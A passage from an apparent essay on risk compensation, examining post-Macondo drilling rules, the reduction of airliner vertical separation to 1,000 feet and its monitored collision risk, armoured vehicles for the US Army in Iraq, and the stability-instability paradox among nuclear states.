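Lars Herbst, BSEE's regional director, said in 2015 that he believed "absolutely" that it was safe to drill the new deep reservoirs. Such confidence could lead a regulator to approve wells it would once have refused. But BSEE's predecessor had hardly been strict. In April 2010, one of its officials took less than 90 minutes to approve BP's unusually deep cement plug at Macondo. A better test would compare the Gulf with a region that had similar geology and faced the same oil prices but did not change its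 rules.

### The record since 2010

The Gulf has not had another blowout like Macondo, although ageing equipment has caused spills, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Ten Years Into the Gulf Research Program*. There have been smaller blowouts, including one at a gas well under the Hercules 265 rig in July 2013. All 44 people on board evacuated, and the rig burned for two days. The crew had closed the blowout preventer too late, and sand in the escaping gas cut holes in it.

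In 2017, operators reported 1,129 failures of blowout preventer equipment in the Gulf, on more than three quarters of the rigs working there. They found most of the failures during tests and inspections. The 2016 rule had recently made reporting compulsory, so the number is not evidence that preventers had become worse.

A few years without a disaster are weak evidence that the reforms worked. If a blowout like Macondo happened once every 30 years on average, the chance of getting through the 13 years from 2010 to 2023 without one would be about 65 percent. If the reforms had halved the risk, the chance would be about 81 percent. A quiet period was therefore likely even if companies had offset every benefit of the reforms by drilling more dangerous wells.

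The National Academies could not settle the question either. They thought the reforms should be reducing the risk of a major accident, but BSEE's incident figures, though generally low and improving, were not enough to establish a trend. In 2023 they concluded that most of the Gulf industry had considerably improved its management of such risks and was approaching "a middle stage of maturity", but that progress was uneven and critical gaps remained, as World Oil's *Offshore oil and gas risk management improved, but still lacking* (2023) reports. Their findings were mainly about how companies manage risk, and nobody has the accident figures needed to estimate what share of any safety gain was offset.

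## Halving the vertical distance between airliners

Aviation regulators deliberately used a safety gain to fit in more aircraft, and they published their calculation of the risk. Starting in 1997, they halved the vertical distance between airliners at cruising height from 2,000 feet to 1,000, because altimeters had become accurate enough. This let more aircraft fly at heights where they burn less fuel. The regulators also set a limit on the risk of collision, and monitoring agencies estimate every year whether their airspace is within it. The risk from altimeter errors has stayed well within its share of the limit, but mistakes by controllers and pilots have added more risk than the limit allows. Over the North Atlantic, the estimated risk in 2025 was more than four times the limit.

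### Back to 1,000 feet

An airliner's altimeter calculates height from air pressure and becomes less accurate as the aircraft climbs. In 1960, regulators therefore doubled the required vertical distance between aircraft from 1,000 to 2,000 feet, but only above 29,000 feet. The *Manual on a 300 m (1 000 ft) Vertical Separation Minimum* (2012), published by the United Nations' civil aviation agency, ICAO, explains that they based this threshold mainly on how high aircraft could then fly rather than on measurements.

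The fuel shortages of the 1970s gave airlines and governments a strong reason to reconsider. Canada, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United States and four European countries began studying the question in 1982. Six years later, an ICAO panel concluded that a 1,000-foot separation was technically feasible up to 41,000 feet. The North Atlantic adopted it first, on 27 March 1997, and the other regions followed. There are now 13 flight levels between 29,000 and 41,000 feet, instead of seven. ICAO's *AFI RVSM PISC Core Document* (2008), the safety case for Africa, calls the six extra levels the most cost-effective way to handle growing traffic.

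### How regulators calculate the risk

Regulators check a proposed change against a target level of safety, which is a maximum accident rate. The target here is 5 fatal accidents per billion flight hours from any loss of vertical separation. Errors in keeping height, such as those caused by a faulty altimeter, may account for at most 2.5 of these. A collision between two aircraft counts as two accidents, so the overall target allows one collision in 400 million flight hours.

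The panel used only the technical limit of 2.5 when it approved the change in 1988. That limit did not cover errors by controllers who give a wrong instruction or pilots who misunderstand a correct one. The North Atlantic planning group added the overall limit of 5 when it introduced the new rule, because its own records suggested that such mistakes deserved at least as much attention as the equipment.

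Collisions are far too rare for anyone to measure their rate directly, so the agencies estimate it from more common events. ICAO based its technical standard on three quantities:

- An aircraft passes 2.5 others per hour at the next level, all flying the opposite way on the same route.
- The chance that the two are close enough sideways to hit each other, if they were at the same height, is 0.058.
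- The chance that height errors use up the whole 1,000 feet between them is 1.7 in 100 million.

Multiplying them gives the technical limit:

2.5 × 0.058 × 0.000000017 ≈ 2.5 accidents per billion flight hours

The last of the three is the hardest to estimate because almost no aircraft is 1,000 feet off, so the agencies check how often smaller errors occur. Fewer than 2 in 1,000 are allowed to exceed 300 feet, and fewer than 3.5 in a million are allowed to exceed 500 feet. The agencies also look for individual aircraft with bad altimeters. The American agencies that monitor the Pacific and North America found 278 aircraft with large errors between 2016 and 2026, according to ICAO's *Report of the Thirty-First Meeting* (2026), on airspace monitoring in Asia and the Pacific.

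By the same calculation, better navigation increases the risk of collision. Aircraft that follow their routes more exactly are more likely to be directly above one another, so a height error is more likely to end in a collision. Halving the typical sideways error would roughly double the 0.058 and therefore the risk. This is not risk compensation, because it would happen even if nobody flew less carefully.

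Pilots on some routes therefore deliberately fly slightly off course. Over the North Atlantic they should choose at random between the route's centreline and lines one and two nautical miles to its right. Two aircraft flying the same way then have one chance in three of picking the same line, and two flying in opposite directions have one chance in nine. SATMA, which monitors the corridor between Europe and South America, provisionally estimates that such offsets cut the 2025 vertical risk there from 0.31 to 0.14 per billion flight hours. But one North Atlantic operator flew one mile to the right 99.9 percent of the time instead of choosing at random, so the offsets did not protect its own aircraft from each other when they flew the same way.

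### What the monitoring agencies have found

The latest estimates differ widely between regions. All figures are fatal accidents per billion flight hours in 2025.

| Airspace | Height-keeping errors | Mistakes and other causes | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limit | 2.5 | none of its own | 5 |
| North Atlantic | not given separately | not given separately | 22.0 |
| Pacific, without Japan | 0.09 | 7.96 | 8.05 |
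| Japan | 0.35 | 2.86 | 3.21 |
| Asia | 0.84 | 0.71 | 1.55 |

ICAO combines Japan with the rest of the Pacific, which gives an average of 5.67, only slightly above the limit. The risk in that combined area was already above the limit and rising every year from 2016 to 2019. Asia has been below the limit since 2021.

The North Atlantic has the worst recent record. ICAO's *NAT Annual Safety Report* (2025) estimates the vertical risk at 8.8 fatal accidents per billion flight hours in 2022, 20.3 in 2023, 33.1 in 2024 and 22.0 in 2025. The limit is 5. Aircraft flew a record 2.39 million hours there in 2025. With that much traffic, and counting each collision as two accidents, the 2025 rate would produce a collision about every 38 years, compared with every 167 years at the limit. No aircraft collided in 2025, but the chance of a year without a collision is about 97 percent even at the higher rate.

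In 2025, aircraft over the North Atlantic spent a little over three hours, or about 1.4 millionths of their flying time, at heights that controllers weren't keeping clear for them. Two long incidents produced 44 percent of the estimated vertical risk. Without them, the risk estimate would have been 12.4, still more than twice the limit.

The most common cause was poor coordination between control centres. For example, a centre may tell its neighbour to expect an aircraft at 35,000 feet, then move it to 36,000 and forget to pass on the change. The neighbour may then put another aircraft at 36,000. In July 2025, Malaysia's aviation regulator, CAAM, warned airlines and controllers about these errors in *Elevated Risk of Mid Air Collision at Airspace Boundaries in RVSM Airspace*. Pilots also failed to act on new routes sent by text message, or followed the wrong procedure when avoiding bad weather.

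None of this suggests that controllers became careless because altimeters improved. Reports of deviations of all kinds over the North Atlantic rose by 38 percent in 2025. ICAO attributes the rise mainly to the removal of the separate clearance that crews used to need before crossing the ocean. Traffic had also grown, and people were reporting more of their errors.

### What they did about it

The most successful response was on the routes between the American mainland and Hawaii. Controllers there got a tool that warns them of conflicts caused by wrong handover information, although they have to start each check themselves. Estimated risk fell from 15.1 in 2024 to 6.4 in 2025, mostly because the errors lasted half as long, even though their number rose slightly, from 40 to 42. After another aircraft over the Pacific spent 64 minutes at the wrong height, the responsible centre changed its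 software and retrained its controllers.

Satellites now pick up position signals from aircraft over the North Atlantic that are far from any radar. ICAO's *Safety Performance Measures & Targets* (2026) lists two mistakes that went unnoticed for 170 and 77 minutes, and the satellite signals should help with mistakes like these. Controllers also ask crews to confirm their routes and next waypoints, which has prevented many deviations.

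Other fixes have been slow. Asia and the Pacific have 13 official "hot spots" for handover errors, and nine have been on the list since 2015. At one, between Incheon in South Korea and Shanghai, South Korea traced 77 of 82 incidents in 2025 to controllers. It had finished its side of an automatic data link in June 2023, but China said technical problems prevented a trial. The receiving centre caught all 86 height errors reported there in 2025 before the aircraft entered its airspace, so the errors added nothing to the estimated risk.

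Low estimates are somewhat suspect because they depend on people reporting their own and each other's mistakes. South Korea reported one deviation per 2,092 flight hours in 2025, and Southeast Asia one per 46,259. Some of the difference may be real, but the agency that monitors Southeast Asia suspects that some mistakes go unreported. MIDRMA's *RVSM Safety Monitoring Report (SMR) 2025* (2026) puts the Middle East well below the limit, but says that several countries report deviations poorly and send incomplete traffic data. A region could therefore meet the target partly by failing to report its errors.

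### The safety gain that planners may not use

Airliners also carry a collision warning system, which tells the pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes dangerously close. ICAO required it on large airliners worldwide from 2003 and on smaller ones from 2005. ICAO forbids planners from using the system as a reason to let aircraft fly even closer together. In November 1989, it had already told air traffic services to use the same procedures whether or not an aircraft had the system.

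Carpenter (2004), in *ACAS safety studies*, says that planners applying the rule should first decide whether a change is safe without the warning system. They should then check whether the system would still reduce collisions under the new arrangements. If it would not, aircraft should not use it there.

If planners counted the system but overestimated its benefit, there could be more collisions than if aircraft had never carried it, as with the hypothetical drilling company that overestimated its blowout preventer. Estimates of the benefit vary widely. In most of the studies that Carpenter reviews, the estimated risk with the system is between 1 and 30 percent of the risk without it. The benefit depends heavily on the airspace and on whether pilots obey the warnings, and the system occasionally causes a collision.

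The operators overfilled the tank because they came to rely on a cut-off meant as a back-up. ICAO's rule prevents planners from relying on the warning system in the same way. Controllers and pilots may still relax because the system is there, but nobody can use that confidence to justify an official reduction in the distance between aircraft.

### Risk compensation or an open trade?

Halving the distance fits the definition of risk compensation. Better altimeters would have made flying at the old distance safer, but regulators used them to put aircraft closer together. ICAO also lets planners accept more frequent passings if aircraft in a region keep their height better than the standard requires, as long as the technical risk stays below 2.5. Its manual advises "great care", because aircraft new to the region may only just meet the standard.

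Further reductions are under study. In initial assessments, an ICAO panel found that the 1,000-foot rule could technically extend above 41,000 feet. *Collision Risk in extended 500 ft RVSM Airspace with geometric altimetry* examines halving the distance again, to 500 feet, using satellites instead of air pressure to measure height. It finds that the technical risk could in theory narrowly meet the target.

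There are also good reasons not to equate this with a driver speeding up because he has better brakes. Regulators decided beforehand how much risk they would accept, and they set the technical limit mostly by projecting past accident rates forward so as to require an improvement. Height-keeping errors produce only about a third of the permitted risk in Asia and less than a tenth in the Pacific. Part of the safety gain also happened only because the distance was halved, since airlines had to meet stricter equipment and maintenance standards to use the new levels, and some would probably not have paid for this otherwise. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the risk with the new equipment and the old distance, so it is unknown how much of the safety gain was offset.

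I would call this risk compensation with a limit on one part of the risk. The technical risk has stayed within its limit, but exceeding the limit on overall risk does not oblige anyone to go back to 2,000 feet. Under ICAO's manual, a region that exceeds it should find the causes and try to reduce the risk. The North Atlantic has been over the overall limit every year since at least 2022, and its aircraft still fly with 1,000 feet of vertical separation.

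Restoring the old vertical distance might not make flying much safer. With half as many levels, each would hold about twice as many aircraft, so an aircraft that strayed into the wrong level would be more likely to meet another. The old distance would mainly protect against smaller errors, such as a climb that overshoots by 1,000 feet. The high estimates are therefore poor evidence that the new rule itself made flying more dangerous.

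More worryingly, regulators may meet the target by changing how they measure the risk. The North Atlantic safety group plans to review whether the target is realistic for current operations, and from the 2026 figures onwards a new model will give less weight to unusually long incidents. The new model is a sensible response to the old one's failure to fully reflect what controllers can now see by satellite, but such changes make progress hard to judge. ICAO's *North Atlantic Annual Safety Report* (2024) attributes a 36 percent fall in the risk of sideways collisions partly to a new method of estimating it. Publishing the old and new estimates side by side for a few years would show how much of any improvement was real.

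The target also limits risk per flight hour, not per year. North Atlantic flying time was 16 percent higher in 2025 than in 2019, so the number of accidents the target allows each year also rose by 16 percent. The extra levels helped make room for this traffic, although demand for travel probably explains most of the growth.

### Why aviation could do this

Regulators could make this trade because they could measure the relevant errors. An aircraft flying 300 feet too high harms nobody, but the error helps regulators estimate the chance of one flying 1,000 feet too high. Such errors are common enough for regulators to check every year whether flights meet the safety standard, without waiting for a collision. A cement job on an oil well gives far less warning, and AI companies' safety policies usually set thresholds for what a model can do rather than for a measured accident rate.

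They also had fifteen years between the start of the studies and the first use of the new distance, and the North Atlantic already had records of operational errors to learn from. Even so, the 1988 decision was based on the errors that were easiest to calculate. In the Pacific outside Japan, the errors it left out now produce almost 90 times as much estimated risk as the height-keeping errors it included.

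Competition did little harm because no airline could choose its own vertical distance from other aircraft. An airline could not save fuel by flying 800 feet above or below its rivals and so press them to do the same. Every operator has to meet the same equipment standard, an approval from one region is valid in the others, and controllers keep unapproved aircraft farther apart or out of the airspace.

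## Armoured vehicles for the US Army in Iraq

Between late 2005 and 2008, the US Army twice replaced thousands of its everyday vehicles in Iraq with better-protected ones. The economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan found that the first replacement saved infantry soldiers' lives, while the second, at about $600,000 a vehicle, saved hardly any more. They suggested that soldiers may have taken more risks in safer vehicles and that insurgents may have changed their targets. Some units changed what they drove and how far, which is unusually direct evidence of risk compensation inside an organization. But this evidence mostly concerns the first replacement, and the study covers too few deaths to establish whether changes in behaviour offset the protection that the second one added.

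### The two programmes

Homemade bombs became the insurgents' main weapon within three months of the 2003 invasion. They caused between 50 and 80 percent of American deaths from the summer of 2005 to the spring of 2008, according to *MRAPs, Irregular Warfare, and Pentagon Reform* (Lamb, Schmidt and Fitzsimmons, 2009).

The Army began the war with many light vehicles that cost about $50,000 each and gave little protection. It replaced them with medium-armoured vehicles, mainly Humvees armoured at the factory, for about $170,000 each. It then replaced about 9,000 of the medium vehicles with heavy ones known as MRAPs (mine-resistant, ambush-protected), which sit high off the ground and have a V-shaped hull that deflects a blast from below. Rohlfs and Sullivan (2010), in *The Cost-Effectiveness of the Army's Medium and Heavy Tactical Wheeled Vehicles*, date the first replacement programme to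 late 2005 through early 2008 and the second to late 2007 through 2008.

Politicians and generals had high hopes for the heavy vehicles. Biden (2007), in *MRAP*, a speech to the Senate, said that commanders expected them to cut deaths and injuries from roadside bombs by 67 to 80 percent. He put the bombs' share of all American deaths at about 70 percent. If nothing else changed, total deaths should therefore have fallen by about half:

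0.7 × 0.67 ≈ 0.47, and 0.7 × 0.80 = 0.56

### Deaths per battalion

The main study is *The Cost-Effectiveness of Armored Tactical Wheeled Vehicles for Overseas U.S. Army Operations* (Rohlfs and Sullivan, 2011). It uses monthly records from roughly a fifth of the Army's battalions in Iraq over 71 months. It relates each battalion's monthly deaths to the number of light, medium and heavy vehicles the battalion had, and estimates how deaths change when a battalion replaces 100 light vehicles with 100 medium or heavy ones.

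A simple comparison would be misleading, because the Army may have sent armour first to the units in most danger and the fighting rose and fell sharply from month to month. Rohlfs and Sullivan therefore ran seven versions of their analysis with different controls. Some compare battalions in the same province in the same month, so that a lull in Baghdad is not credited to a vehicle that had just arrived. The versions they prefer also compare each battalion with itself over time.

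| Type of unit | Medium for light: change in deaths a month per 100 vehicles | Heavy for light: change in deaths a month per 100 vehicles | Change in driving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Infantry | −0.04 to −0.43 | −0.05 to −0.31 | None that is clear |
| Armoured and cavalry | −0.03 to +0.21 | −0.06 to +0.31 | Fewer miles in tanks and other tracked vehicles |
| Administrative and support | 0 to +0.12 | −0.02 to +0.08 | None that is clear |
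| Artillery, engineers, military police and ordnance | −0.02 to −0.28 | −0.01 to −0.31 | Many more miles in the new vehicles |

Medium armour seems to have reduced infantry deaths. All seven estimates of its effect are negative, although only two are statistically distinguishable from zero even by a loose standard. In the preferred estimates, the Army paid between $1.1 million and $9.1 million for each life saved, compared with the usual American benchmark of $7.5 million for the acceptable cost of saving a life.

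Rohlfs and Sullivan made the bolder claim, in a 2012 Foreign Affairs essay quoted in Inside Defense's *MRAP Money*, that the infantry saved one life for every seven medium vehicles. That figure matches the largest estimates in their study if each vehicle serves for three years. The smallest estimate implies one life saved for about every 63 vehicles.

Heavy vehicles did no better than medium ones. Across the seven versions, medium vehicles had an average of 0.017 fewer deaths a month per 100 vehicles, a negligible difference. For the extra cost to pass the same benchmark, heavy vehicles would have had to save 0.161 more lives a month.

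The results for armoured and cavalry units are the strangest. In estimates with few statistical controls, armour made little difference to their deaths. In those with the most controls, deaths rose with both kinds of vehicle, and the increase for heavy vehicles was statistically significant.

### What the units drove

The study's behavioural evidence comes from an appendix on mileage. The average light, medium or heavy vehicle covered 467 miles a month.

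Artillery, engineer and military police units drove much more once they had armour. Each medium vehicle that replaced a light one added between 344 and 989 miles a month to the battalion's total, and each heavy one added between 602 and 690. The units do not seem to have driven their other vehicles any less, so most of this was extra driving. Deaths in these units did not rise, and probably fell. The extra time on dangerous roads may have offset some of the armour's protection, but clearly not all of it.

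One rival explanation is administrative. By the later part of the war, units used their remaining light vehicles only on bases. A battalion that replaced one of these with a vehicle allowed off base would record many more miles, even if its commanders were no more willing to take risks. The extra protection would still have come with extra exposure, but the exposure would have resulted from a standing order.

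Armoured and cavalry units, which had tanks and other tracked vehicles, changed differently. Each medium vehicle that replaced a light one was associated with about 62 fewer miles a month driven in tracked vehicles. At that rate, 37 replacements would have eliminated the average battalion's roughly 2,300 tracked miles a month, so the direction of the change is more believable than its size. Commanders apparently sent armoured Humvees where they might once have sent tanks. If the Humvees protected their crews less well than the tanks did, making the lighter vehicles safer could have put soldiers in more danger.

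Rohlfs and Sullivan offer this as a possible reason for the extra deaths. The explanation fits medium vehicles better than heavy ones. The Congressional Research Service's *Mine-Resistant, Ambush-Protected (MRAP) Vehicles* (2011) reports the Pentagon's casualty rates as 22 percent for the armoured Humvee, 15 percent for the Abrams tank and 6 percent for the MRAP. By these figures, a crew that moved from a tank to a Humvee was at greater risk, but one that moved to an MRAP was much safer. Yet the estimated rise in deaths is larger for the heavy vehicles. Tanks may have protected soldiers by scaring off attackers, or insurgents may have kept their biggest bombs for tanks, which would make tanks look less protective than they were.

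Tracked driving also fell less with heavy vehicles, by 43 miles in one version and a statistically insignificant 9 in the other. Heavy vehicles were therefore associated with more tank use than medium ones. For the infantry, the mileage estimates change sign depending on the controls, so it is unclear whether they drove more or less.

### Survival in an explosion

The Pentagon reported far better results. Ashton Carter, the deputy defence secretary, said that troops were 14 times more likely to survive a roadside bomb in an MRAP than in a Humvee (The Washington Times, 2012). This can't be literally true, because well over a fourteenth of the soldiers in bombed Humvees survived. He presumably meant that soldiers in MRAPs were a fourteenth as likely to die.

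Even so, a vehicle can be 14 times safer in an explosion but reduce a battalion's total deaths by a much smaller factor. Suppose a force in Humvees loses 20 soldiers a year, 14 to bombs that hit vehicles and 6 in other ways. MRAPs should cut the 14 to 1, leaving 7 deaths. If the soldiers now drive twice as far and meet twice as many bombs, 2 will die in vehicles, and the total will be 8. If insurgents also attack more soldiers on foot and double the other deaths to 12, the total will be 14. The force would then save 6 lives a year instead of the expected 13.

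Deaths per battalion reflect all of these changes because the measure includes every soldier's death, wherever it happens and whatever led to it. Survival per explosion leaves out how often soldiers encounter bombs and what happens to them outside the vehicle. Rohlfs and Sullivan deliberately did not hold driving constant, since a general who buys vehicles needs to know how many soldiers will die once everyone has reacted to the vehicles.

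In this invented example, extra driving accounts for only one of the seven lives the force failed to save. Extra driving alone would cancel the vehicle's advantage only if soldiers encountered 14 times as many bombs. If Carter's figure was even roughly right, bolder driving cannot be the main reason heavy armour seemed to add nothing.

The Pentagon's MRAP programme office estimated that the vehicles had saved as many as 40,000 lives, 10,000 of them in Iraq. It based this on the number of attacks and the number of troops inside the vehicles. Some defence experts told journalists that the estimate seemed too high. The Iraq figure certainly seems too high, because Lamb and colleagues count 4,221 American deaths there from all causes up to the end of 2008, most of them before the heavy vehicles arrived.

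The insurgents' reaction was probably more important than the soldiers'. According to Lamb and colleagues, the share of bombs that caused casualties fell from over 50 percent early in the war to under 10 percent by the autumn of 2007, partly because of armoured Humvees. The insurgents set off more bombs to compensate and killed more Americans than before. The Congressional Research Service reports that insurgents in Afghanistan built larger bombs that negated much of the protection of a newer MRAP, and that the Pentagon then added more armour.

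The enemy's change in behaviour undoes a safety gain, but it is not risk compensation by the Army. No enemy adapts to roof bolts or altimeters, so a smaller fall in deaths than expected is weaker evidence of bolder behaviour in a war than in a mine.

### Gayl's objections

Franz Gayl, a civilian scientist who had lobbied the Marine Corps to buy blast-resistant trucks and later became a whistleblower, thought the study was badly wrong. In *Incomplete Rohlfs--Sullivan Analysis of the Cost-Effectiveness of Armored Tactical Wheeled Vehicles* (2013), he complained that the study did not examine what had killed the soldiers or compare how well the vehicles survived attacks. He also thought it assumed that heavy vehicles made units behave worse and discounted evidence that the units behaved better.

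He wanted researchers to go through casualty reports attack by attack. Breaking Defense's *The Great MRAP Debate* quotes his figure, from the Pentagon's inspector general, that similar bombs killed four or five soldiers in armoured Humvees for every one in an MRAP. The article's reporter and six other people had survived a bomb of about 250 pounds while riding in an MRAP in Afghanistan.

Rohlfs and Sullivan (2013), in *A comment on evaluating the cost-effectiveness of armored tactical wheeled vehicles*, replied that they did not dispute any of this and agreed that an MRAP is the safest place to be when a bomb goes off. They objected that relying on attack-by-attack figures means assuming that soldiers and insurgents behave the same way regardless of the vehicle. They also mentioned soldiers who avoided certain dirt roads and bridges because the vehicles were too heavy. This change in behaviour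 has nothing to do with feeling safe.

They overstated one piece of evidence. They wrote that armoured units relied more on wheeled vehicles and less on tanks when heavy vehicles replaced light and medium ones. The mileage figures in their 2011 appendix support this for the change from light to medium vehicles, but not from medium to heavy.

Gayl had a better argument, based on how insurgents responded to MRAPs. He told Breaking Defense that the vehicles had forced them to attack less often, use up their stores of explosives faster and expose themselves more while preparing attacks. If so, MRAPs protected everyone nearby, including soldiers in Humvees. The study's comparisons of battalions in the same province and month would miss that benefit, because deaths would fall in all of them. These comparisons could also overstate the MRAP's benefit if insurgents avoided battalions that had MRAPs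 and attacked neighbouring ones instead. Rohlfs and Sullivan acknowledge that their estimates leave out any general fall in the number of attacks.

Gayl also noted that the Army had some heavy vehicles in Iraq, perhaps 350 by his estimate, before its records of them begin. Rohlfs and Sullivan conceded that the records were incomplete but argued that a few hundred vehicles would hardly change the result, because the Army had 8,500 at the peak. Outsiders cannot check this, because the Pentagon restricts the data to its own employees and contractors.

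Lamb (2017) also claims in *Tell-Tale MRAPS* that the study ignores the wounded, but the study includes injury estimates. For the infantry, medium armour prevented roughly one to six injuries for each life it saved. The injury estimates for heavy armour vary too widely to be useful.

### A quiet period and few deaths

The heavy vehicles arrived when the war was already calming down, so there were fewer attacks in which their armour could save lives. Violence had dropped sharply from the summer of 2007, as more American troops arrived and Sunni tribal leaders began to cooperate with them. The average medium vehicle in the study belonged to a battalion in which someone died or was wounded in combat on 0.443 days a month, compared with 0.101 days for the average heavy vehicle.

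Rohlfs and Sullivan made a rough correction by multiplying the effect of heavy vehicles by four. In their preferred versions for infantry, replacing medium vehicles with heavy ones then costs between $1.4 million and $4.1 million per life saved, well below the $7.5 million benchmark. They call this result only "very suggestive", and multiplying an uncertain estimate by four also quadruples its uncertainty. But the correction reverses their main finding about MRAPs without assuming any change in how careful people were.

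The small number of deaths in the data is an even bigger problem. The infantry battalions in the sample each lost an average of 0.048 soldiers a month, which comes to about 39 deaths over 815 battalion-months. Their death rate was also much lower than that of the Army as a whole in Iraq, about 0.08 deaths per 1,000 soldiers a month compared with 0.28, so the sample seems to have missed much of the worst fighting.

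With so few deaths, the study could hardly have detected the benefit that Biden promised. The average infantry battalion had about 86 light, medium and heavy vehicles and lost about 0.056 soldiers a month per 100 vehicles. Halving that rate would save 0.028. The seven estimates of the difference between heavy and medium vehicles run from 0.048 fewer deaths to 0.152 more, a range seven times as wide as that saving. Even if heavy vehicles had prevented every death in such a battalion, they would have fallen short of the 0.161 needed to justify their price.

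The Army expected heavy armour to halve deaths, but in the infantry results they barely changed. Taken at face value, this implies an offset share of about 1, though the results would also be unsurprising if the true share were 0.

The evidence for the MRAP is also weak. Lamb and colleagues note that bombs caused almost 60 percent of American casualties when the vehicles began to arrive in November 2007 and 5 percent a year later, when there were 10,000 of them. A general decline in violence that affected all weapons equally would not explain the falling share, but insurgents could have planted fewer bombs or switched to other weapons. Total casualties had also begun to fall before many of the vehicles arrived.

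### Who adjusted, and what the Army got for it

The people who bought the vehicles do not seem to have accepted more danger because of them. Robert Gates, the defence secretary, pushed the MRAP programme through to save lives, though most of the Pentagon's leaders had resisted it.

The main changes in strategy do not fit risk compensation either. In 2006, while medium vehicles were replacing light ones, General George Casey was pulling American forces back to protected bases to reduce casualties, whereas risk compensation would predict the opposite. His successor, David Petraeus, sent them out among the population in 2007, before the Army had more than a few heavy vehicles.

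Any adjustment therefore came from lower-ranking officers, who decided which vehicles went out, how often and on which roads. The study records only each battalion's mileage, so it can't show whether a colonel planned more patrols or a sergeant picked the Humvee over the tank. Either choice would be more like that of a driver with better brakes than that of the regulators who halved the distance between airliners, because nobody calculated beforehand how much danger the extra driving would add.

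Extra driving may also have been worth the danger. A car driver gains a few minutes by speeding up, whereas military police and engineers have to go out to patrol roads, escort convoys and clear bombs. A unit that never left its base would have very few deaths but would accomplish nothing. Government Executive's *New style of war key to success in Iraq* (2007) describes a California National Guard company south of Baghdad that cut bomb attacks in its sector by 90 percent by staying out in town as much as its superiors would allow. Such exposure can eventually make soldiers safer. Lamb and colleagues argue that armour helps with this, because protected troops can respond quickly to an ambush and are more confident about going out.

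But that company worked largely on foot. The Christian Science Monitor's *Will MRAPs become white elephants?* reported fears in the Pentagon that heavy vehicles would cut troops off from the people they were supposed to protect. So the military value of the extra miles depends on what the soldiers would otherwise have done. If they would have stayed on base, the Army gave up some of the added safety to run more patrols. If they would have walked, they were probably safer in the vehicles, but the Army may have lost contact with the population. The mileage records cover only vehicles, so they cannot show which of these happened.

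## States protected by nuclear weapons and alliances

National leaders may also take more risks when their country is better protected. In 1965 the American political scientist Glenn Snyder suggested that nuclear weapons could have this effect. If both sides are too afraid of nuclear war to fight an all-out war, a smaller one looks safer. The idea fits India and Pakistan fairly well, but most other pairs of nuclear states show little sign of it. Defence pacts seem to embolden states mainly when allies promise help too freely. The evidence that safer nuclear weapons led governments to spread them more widely is mostly circumstantial.

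### The stability-instability paradox

Political scientists call Snyder's idea the stability-instability paradox. The nuclear balance is stable if a conflict is unlikely to end in nuclear war, and Snyder thought this stability would make fighting without nuclear weapons more likely. Leaders are showing risk compensation if they start border clashes because they expect nuclear weapons to keep the clashes small.

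People also use the name for a different argument, in which a weak state attacks because its stronger enemy fears nuclear war. *No paradox here* (Bailo and Goldsmith, 2021) describes Robert Powell's model of this. In the model, a state that uses more of its army is more likely to win, but also more likely to set off a nuclear war. India has the stronger army but does not dare use all of it against Pakistan, so Pakistan can get away with small attacks that the threat of a large Indian response would otherwise deter.

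Both arguments describe a state using up a safety gain, but they lead to opposite predictions. If nuclear war became less likely to start by accident or in panic, Snyder would expect more small conflicts. Powell's model suggests that India could then use more of its strength, so Pakistan would have to be more careful.

Trager's *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (2024) supports Snyder with a formal model in which a strong incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons makes conventional war much less likely. Robert Jervis, who helped develop the stability-instability paradox, doubted that it would have much effect in practice, because a state that started a small war could never be sure of controlling it.

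### Counting wars between nuclear states

The best-known statistical support comes from *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus, 2009), which compared pairs of countries across the whole international system. When both countries had nuclear weapons, the odds of war fell steeply, but the two took more risks in lesser disputes. When only one had them, disputes and war became more likely.

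Bell and Miller (2013) reran the analysis and found a computational error that had exaggerated the deterrent effect several million times. According to their full paper, *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015), earlier work implied that two nuclear states were 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war. The data were too limited to support such a figure. Bailo and Goldsmith count only 1,115 years of observations for all nuclear pairs combined between 1954 and 2010. Even with no wars in those observations, the data would be consistent with a true rate of about one war every 370 years per pair.

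With corrected methods, Bell and Miller found that pairs of nuclear-armed states were not significantly less likely to fight wars than non-nuclear pairs. They also did not have more low-level conflict once the analysis accounted for how much they had fought before getting the weapons. These findings undermine both halves of the paradox, but the lack of a statistically significant result does not prove that nuclear weapons have no effect, especially with so few wars to study.

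Bell and Miller found more low-level conflict between nuclear states and non-nuclear ones. They thought this was because nuclear states acquire wider interests and so get into disputes with new opponents, not because they use the weapons as a shield against stronger enemies. But *Does the Bomb Really Embolden* reanalysed the statistical evidence for emboldening and found it less robust than claimed. It found more robust evidence that other states were less likely to start disputes with a nuclear state.

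These studies may also have counted the wrong conflicts, because the United States and the Soviet Union mostly fought through other countries and armed groups, as in Angola and Afghanistan. In *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, Atwell and Logan (2026) added these indirect conflicts to the data and found them significantly more common between nuclear states. Snyder's theory predicts this, but two superpowers with interests all over the world might well have backed opposite sides in civil wars even without nuclear weapons.

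There are very few relevant cases. Bailo and Goldsmith list 44 nuclear pairs, 25 of which had no conflict at all. Their averages imply that five pairs produced about 86 percent of all the measured conflict, and that India and Pakistan alone produced more than a quarter. Adding thousands of non-nuclear pairs makes the sample look large, but pairs such as Tanzania and Turkey were never likely to fight, so their peaceful record is little evidence of how India and Pakistan would have behaved without nuclear weapons.

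States also tend to seek nuclear weapons because they are already in danger. In *Nuclear weapons as shields*, Beardsley and Asal (2009) studied all international crises from 1945 to 2000 and found that states with nuclear weapons programmes were more prone to crises. A simple comparison could therefore make it look as if the weapons caused a rivalry that had led a state to build them. After correcting for two such selection effects, they found that nuclear weapons made opponents more restrained in using violence but had little effect on how often crises occurred.

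Bailo and Goldsmith tried to avoid these problems by studying three rivalries separately. For each, they combined several other pairs of countries, in which at most one country had nuclear weapons, into an artificial pair with a similar history of conflict. They then checked whether the real pair fought more than the artificial one after both countries in the real pair had nuclear weapons.

India and Pakistan clearly had more conflict after 1990 than the artificial pair used for comparison, but China and India did not after 1988. Conflict between the United States and North Korea after 2006 was slightly lower than in their artificial pair, though only four years of data were available. The China–India result fits Powell's model, because neither country cared enough about their border to risk much for it. The North Korean result does not fit, because under the model a weak state with a great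 deal at stake should have become bolder.

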